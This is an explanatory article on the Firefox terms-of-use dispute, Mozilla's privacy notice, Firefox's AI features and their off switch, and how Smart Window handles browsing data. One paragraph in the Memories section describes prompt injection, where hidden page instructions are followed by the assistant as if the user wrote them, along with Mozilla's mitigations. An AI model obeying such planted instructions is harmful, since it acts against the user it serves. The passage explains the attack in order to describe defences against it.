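Some users thought Mozilla wanted to use their input to train AI. MSPoweruser's *Folks are moving away from Firefox as Mozilla updates new ToS* quotes one who thought the clause sounded like "boilerplate AI harvesting language". The suspicion was understandable. *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input* (Wheeler, 2025), a memo for a project that tracks companies' terms, noted that broad licences often leave room for secondary uses, at a time of growing argument over training data.

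The original clause neither mentioned AI training nor ruled it out. Mozilla could have argued that a model trained on everyone's input would help everyone navigate the web, but that argument would have been weak because the clause tied the help to what each user indicated. The revision weakened it further by limiting Mozilla to doing what users request, since a user who writes an email is not requesting AI training.

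Neither of Mozilla's two February posts mentions AI. They said Mozilla could use data only as described in the *Firefox Privacy Notice*, which Mozilla can change. In the mid-2026 version of the notice, Mozilla promises not to use web pages, PDFs and images for AI training without explicit consent when they are handled by AI features that run on the user's device, such as translation.

That promise does not cover all user data. In some regions, Mozilla builds models from people's clicks and views on the start page to personalise stories and advertisements. The notice describes nothing like training a chatbot on private messages. Mozilla cannot see conversations with other companies' chatbots in the Firefox sidebar, and what happens to those conversations depends on the provider's terms. Smart Window has a separate privacy notice.

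### The terms and the privacy notice now

The first terms also required users to follow Mozilla's Acceptable Use Policy, which sets rules on conduct. One user objected that people under a repressive government might break the policy just by speaking freely. Mozilla removed the reference on 28 February, saying it was causing "more confusion than clarity". The 2026 *Firefox Terms of Use* still forbid using Firefox to violate "any applicable laws or regulations", so a dissident who uses it to post illegal criticism of a government still breaks them. Mozilla can also end anyone's access at any time and for any reason, but it would rarely learn of a breach if it knows as little about people's browsing as it says.

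These terms apply only to the ready-to-run version of Firefox. The source code remains under the Mozilla Public License and other open-source licences, so anyone can still copy it, change it and distribute the result. This was an important part of Mozilla's defence, but, as Forrester observed, most people use the ready-to-run version. The volunteers who maintain Nixpkgs, a software collection for Linux, changed the licence label on their copy of Mozilla's build from the Mozilla Public License to "Firefox Terms of Use", citing the rule against illegal use.

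The privacy notice has changed more than the terms. Mozilla (2025) announced a new version, effective 17 December, that allows Firefox to fetch search suggestions from Mozilla as people type. Firefox does this by default in the United States, but users can turn it off. The text passes through a proxy server that hides the user's IP address, so Mozilla should not be able to tell who typed it. Advertising partners may receive limited information such as device type, approximate location and the category of content viewed.

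Privacy advocates disagree about how much this permits. In *Firefox shares browsing data and other unique info*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one side pointed out that the notice lists "browsing data" and "unique identifiers" among the data Mozilla uses for marketing, and that it allows disclosure to partners. The other side quoted the notice's statement that Firefox does not share browsing history or search queries with marketing technology partners. The lists cover everything Mozilla processes for a given purpose, including data that never leaves the device, so they do not show that advertisers receive anyone's history. However, the complaint about vagueness is fair in one respect, because the lists also don't show which data each partner gets.

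By January 2026 Mozilla was again promising in its privacy FAQ, "We never sell your personal data", and the statement was still there in November. The FAQ does not define "sell", and Mozilla still shares some data with advertising partners. Mozilla has not explained in the FAQ why the promise is safe to make now if California's definition of "sell" made it unsafe in February 2025.

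## The dispute over AI features in Firefox

Mozilla had already lost some users' trust over its 2025 terms of use when it announced in December of that year that Firefox would become an AI browser. Many users objected, and Mozilla responded with a switch to turn the AI off. The objections are stronger for some features than for others, because some send text from web pages to outside companies while others send nothing off the user's device.

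### The AI features

Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists five generative AI features in the desktop browser. Smart Window is a sixth.

| Feature | What it does | Where the data goes | Opt-in or opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Translates web pages | Stays on the device | Opt-out |
| Alt text in PDFs | Suggests descriptions of images for people who can't see them | Stays on the device | Opt-out |
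| Tab groups | Suggests names for groups of tabs, and related tabs to add | Stays on the device | Opt-out |
| Link previews | Lists a page's key points when the user clicks and holds a link | Stays on the device | Opt-out |
| Sidebar chatbot | Opens a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT beside the page | To the chatbot's company | Offered by default, but the user has to choose a chatbot |
| Smart Window | Answers questions using tabs, history and the web | To Mozilla, then to an outside model | Opt-in |

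The first four rely on small models that Firefox downloads. They are opt-out in that Firefox offers them until the user blocks them, though users can ignore a link preview or a suggested tab group without losing anything.

### The backlash

An earlier dispute over AI at Mozilla concerned its support pages, which volunteers translate, rather than the browser's features. On 22 October 2025, Mozilla introduced a machine-translation bot to the Japanese pages. On 4 November, the leader of the Japanese volunteers, who had contributed for more than 20 years, announced that the group was disbanding. According to the leader, the bot did not follow the group's guidelines and overrode its work. It also approved its own updates after 72 hours, too soon for the group to use them to train newcomers.

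An Italian volunteer was less hostile in *SUMO community discussions*, on Mozilla's forum for support contributors. The volunteer wrote that the bot translated new articles quite accurately but changed text it should have left alone when it updated old ones. The volunteer wanted each language community to decide whether to use the bot.

On 16 December 2025, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation and published his plans on Mozilla's blog. Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser", and Mozilla would look for income beyond search. He promised that AI would always be optional and easy to turn off. According to Slashdot's *Mozilla's New CEO Bets Firefox's Future on AI*, he announced an "AI Mode" for 2026 with a choice of models, and said Mozilla would not train its own large language model.

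One user replied with an open letter on Reddit, which PhoneArena summarised as saying that Firefox didn't need AI features and that Mozilla should work on the features that really matter. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* quotes the letter's argument that people love Firefox precisely because it isn't Google or Microsoft. According to TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'*, Enzor-DeMeo answered in the comments that browsers have to appeal to many kinds of people. He also promised "a real kill switch" in the first quarter of 2026. His reply made some users angrier.

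Jake Archibald, a Firefox developer, said on Mozilla's Mastodon account for web developers that the switch would remove all AI features and keep them from returning unless the user turned them back on. According to vasudev-gm's *Firefox Developer Says a Global "AI Kill Switch" Is Planned* (2025), he also said the features would be opt-in, but acknowledged a grey area because people disagree about whether a new toolbar button counts as opt-in. A reader commenting on Holguin's *After backlash over Firefox AI plans* (2025) argued that anything that needs a kill switch must have been on by default. That goes slightly too far, since a switch that hides buttons and pop-ups would be useful even if every feature started switched off. But most people would not call a feature opt-in if Firefox offers it unasked.

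Mozilla kept to its schedule, announcing in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* that the switch would arrive with Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and that users' choices would persist through later updates. Enzor-DeMeo wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that the backlash had been "a gut punch" and that he deserved it.

### What the critics object to

#### Privacy

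A browser handles almost everything its user does online, including medical searches and private messages. Alex Kontos has maintained Waterfox, one of several Firefox forks (browsers that other developers build from Firefox's code), for nearly 15 years. In *No AI\* Here* (2025), he argued that users cannot audit what a large language model does with their data.

The privacy objection is much weaker when the model runs on the user's own device. Techlore, a privacy site, has "zero issues" with AI that is both on-device and open source. Kontos has since claimed that even a local language model can be a privacy risk. But a model cannot send data anywhere by itself, so any leak would have to come through the software around it. The objection is strongest against the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window, which both depend on outside companies.

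#### Unwanted features

Some people don't want to see AI in their browser. The Linux news site OMG! Ubuntu (2026) wrote that Firefox is "forever nagging" users about the sidebar chatbot. Users can stop these prompts by blocking the chatbot, but they have to find the setting first.

Mozilla has a reason to offer features unasked, because someone who has never heard of built-in translation won't look for it in the settings. That is a good reason to tell people about a feature once, but not to show them repeated pop-ups.

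#### Neglect of the browser

The open letter complained that AI takes effort away from the browser itself. Kontos added that Firefox's market share had fallen steadily while Mozilla pursued mainstream users with features its technical users didn't want. The timing doesn't show that those features caused the decline, since Firefox also competes with browsers that come preinstalled on phones and computers.

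Mozilla's AI budget for 2026 covers the whole group, so we can't tell from it what Firefox lost. Ordinary work on the browser has continued. Firefox 155, the September release that brought Smart Window to France, also included two changes to make browsing faster, as Rudra noted in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (2026). Mozilla hopes AI will make it less dependent on Google's money. The critics' best reply is that an AI assistant may not earn much from users who chose Firefox to avoid AI assistants.

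#### Harm to other people

In December 2025, Hidde, a former Mozilla employee, argued that an off switch protects only the person who uses it. Hidde conceded that most of Firefox's AI features looked sensible and that running them locally was good for privacy and energy use. But Hidde was concerned about students who stop reading anything long because AI summarises it, people pushed towards extremism by biased summaries, and data centres getting power ahead of hospitals. Hidde also objected to AI companies' use of artists' work to train their models.

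Firefox probably adds little to these harms, since anyone can open ChatGPT in an ordinary tab. Using local models also addresses part of the complaint about energy. The sidebar is harder to defend, because it gives some of the companies Hidde criticises a place in the browser.

Hidde wanted Mozilla to be honest about risks, including indirect ones, and to leave plenty of room in its plans for features without AI. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* does warn that the assistant may give false or harmful answers. But these are mostly risks to the user, and the page doesn't mention the wider effects that worry Hidde.

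### Where Waterfox draws the line

Several smaller browsers used the dispute to promise less AI. Maruccia's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback* mentions Vivaldi, Pale Moon and Waterfox, whose developer, Kontos, gave the fullest reasons.

His main argument starts from an old technical name for a browser, "user agent", meaning software that acts for its user on the web. If a language model sits between the user and the web, he argues, it interprets pages and reorganises tabs for reasons the user can't examine. The option to turn it off doesn't solve this for people who leave it on, because they would have to keep checking what it had done.

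Kontos did not object to local translation. He first called translation models transparent and language models black boxes. This distinction is weak, because both are neural networks and nobody can simply read how either reaches its output. A day later he revised it, writing that in a browser he trusts a model with one narrow task and output that people can check more than a general model with broad access to people's browsing.

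The revised test is better, and not everything Mozilla has built fails it. Smart Window clearly does. Link previews are harder to judge. They do a single job on the user's device, and anyone can open the page to check the key points, but summarising leaves more choices to the model than translating does.

By September 2026 Kontos was also arguing with his own users, some of whom wanted a browser with no AI. In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs* (2026), he repeated that Waterfox would not include language models, but he refused to drop Mozilla's code changes merely because AI had played a part in them. He pointed out that language models had found more than 420 security bugs in Firefox, and that rejecting the fixes would leave Waterfox users exposed. He also defended spam filters, spellcheckers and other older machine learning, and called a blanket rejection of AI unfair to disabled people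 who rely on tools such as automatic image descriptions. Waterfox's formal policy lets users add outside AI services through extensions.

Kontos has an interest in criticising Firefox because he gains when people leave it. But his September post can't have won him many users, so his distinction is easier to take seriously.

### What the AI controls block

The AI controls are a panel in desktop Firefox's settings. A single switch, "Block AI enhancements", hides the generative AI features and stops pop-ups that promote them. It also applies to any such features Mozilla adds later. Blocking a feature that runs on the device also deletes the model Firefox downloaded for it. Firefox's source code, published on Searchfox, includes Smart Window among the features the switch blocks.

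Users can also turn off all the AI features and then allow one again. firefoxwebdevs, the Mastodon account Archibald had posted from, explained that people had specifically asked to keep translation. In *Appreciating the nuance in configuration*, published on the day of the release, josh (2026) welcomed this flexibility despite disliking the AI features.

The panel leaves out three things that a user might expect a "kill switch" to cover:

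- **Older machine learning.** Firefox can still use systems that classify, rank or personalise, so the switch doesn't stop it from choosing start-page stories on the basis of someone's clicks.
- **Websites and search engines.** A search engine's AI summaries still appear.
- **Extensions that use outside AI services.** The switch affects only extensions that use the AI in Firefox itself.

Mozilla can't control the second group, and it says in its help pages that the panel omits all three. But the boundary between old and new AI is not entirely clear even within Mozilla. Its help page describes translation as generative AI, while Enzor-DeMeo calls it machine learning and contrasts it with features that feel "closer to generative AI".

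### How many people turned AI off?

Enzor-DeMeo reported in August 2026 that about 1% of users had turned AI off completely in the months after the release, and 3% had turned off specific features. "Almost nobody used it," he wrote. He didn't specify which users the percentages cover. If they cover all of Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users, 1% is about two million people, but the base may be smaller because the panel is in desktop Firefox.

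The result fits a prediction by the technology writer Dash (2025), who urged Mozilla to add such a button a month before Enzor-DeMeo announced his plan. Dash thought only "a tiny percentage" of people wanted the button, and that they wrongly assumed everyone else agreed with them.

However, the figures count people who acted, and many who dislike AI may not have. Some don't know the switch exists, and others ignore the features, which takes less effort than blocking them. If a fifth of users would rather have no AI in Firefox, but only one in twenty of those finds the switch and uses it, 1% of users would use it (0.20 × 0.05), the same as Enzor-DeMeo's figure.

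The count may also leave out the people who object most. Hidde was already using a fork without AI when Mozilla announced its plan, and a reader commenting on Holguin's article also planned to keep using forks. If Mozilla took its figures from the usage data that Firefox sends, the count also left out users who have turned that reporting off, and people who do that for privacy are probably more likely than average to block AI.

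Enzor-DeMeo himself warned against concluding that people love AI. He cited a 2026 survey by Pew, a US research organisation, in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

The figures are more useful for comparing features. Three times as many people turned off particular features as turned off everything, and they were more likely to turn off generative features than translation. This pattern supports Mozilla's decision to offer individual controls along with the single switch.

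Usage figures can't settle whether AI should be off by default. If it were, perhaps few people would turn it on, but that wouldn't prove they disliked it. Mozilla could learn more by asking a random sample of users to choose AI on or off when they update Firefox, with neither answer selected in advance.

### Smart Window

Smart Window makes the privacy objection more serious because it uses people's browsing data and sends some of it off the device. Mozilla began offering it gradually in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150. Lausson's *Ça y est, Firefox lance Smart Window en France* (2026) reports that it reached France with Firefox 155 on 1 September 2026. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) describes a wider beta later that month. Users need a Mozilla account, must accept separate terms and, under Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of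 Use* (2026), must be at least 18.

Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* explains what happens to a question, such as a request to compare five pairs of shoes that someone looked at last week:

1. A small model on the device decides whether the question calls for a chat or an ordinary web search.
2. For a chat, the assistant looks through page titles and addresses in the user's history, opens the relevant pages in the background and copies useful content from them.
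3. It adds any relevant "Memories", which are guesses about the user's interests, and sends everything to a Mozilla server.
4. Mozilla forwards the request to an outside language model, which receives Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's.
5. If the model lacks the information, Mozilla queries a search partner. In September 2026 Mozilla announced a partnership with the search company Exa for this purpose, in Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*.
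6. The answer appears with the Memories that the assistant used, and the user can ask again without them.

Hiding the IP address makes it harder to link a question to a person, but the question's content can still reveal who asked it. For example, a question about a named employer and a rare illness might identify the person.

#### Memories

The assistant infers Memories from chats and browsing, including browsing in ordinary Firefox windows but not private ones. By default it does this on a Mozilla server, and Mozilla says it doesn't keep the data afterwards. Firefox stores the Memories on the device, where users can delete them.

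When OMG! Ubuntu tested a beta version in March 2026, the list of Memories included activity from months before the tester had turned on Smart Window. Mozilla called this a mistake and said it would limit Memories to activity after the user opts in. Its current privacy notice does not include that limit. It's FOSS, another Linux site, found "Browsing activity across Firefox" already ticked during setup, so in that test users had to opt out of letting Smart Window use their other browsing, even though Smart Window itself is opt-in.

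An assistant that reads web pages also creates a security problem. A page can contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had written them, an attack called prompt injection. Mozilla restricts some of the assistant's actions when it handles untrusted content or private data. In the March test, Smart Window also couldn't fill in forms or buy things, which limited the damage such an attack could do.

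#### Models and the Mistral warning

At first, users could choose among three models, which Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* lists as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. According to Rudra, Mistral Small 4 replaced OpenAI's model as the "Personalized" option in September 2026 as part of Mozilla's commercial deal with Mistral.

That month Kontos publicly warned about the collaboration's privacy policy. He mentioned the warning in his September post, without repeating its details, and wrote that "even useful tools need boundaries".

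Mozilla comes closest to answering this in its joint announcement with Mistral, where the companies promise that partners "agree to zero data retention" and that Mozilla's servers don't save conversations by default. On its help page about models, Mozilla extends the first promise to every provider. In its privacy notice, though, Mozilla promises only that it won't keep chat logs without permission, and makes no commitment about what the model companies keep. A contract may well bind those companies, but users would be better protected if Mozilla put the promise in the notice too.

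Users can connect their own model to Smart Window, including one that runs on their computer, as Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains. Their prompts then bypass Mozilla's server and its partners' models, although Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with a custom model.
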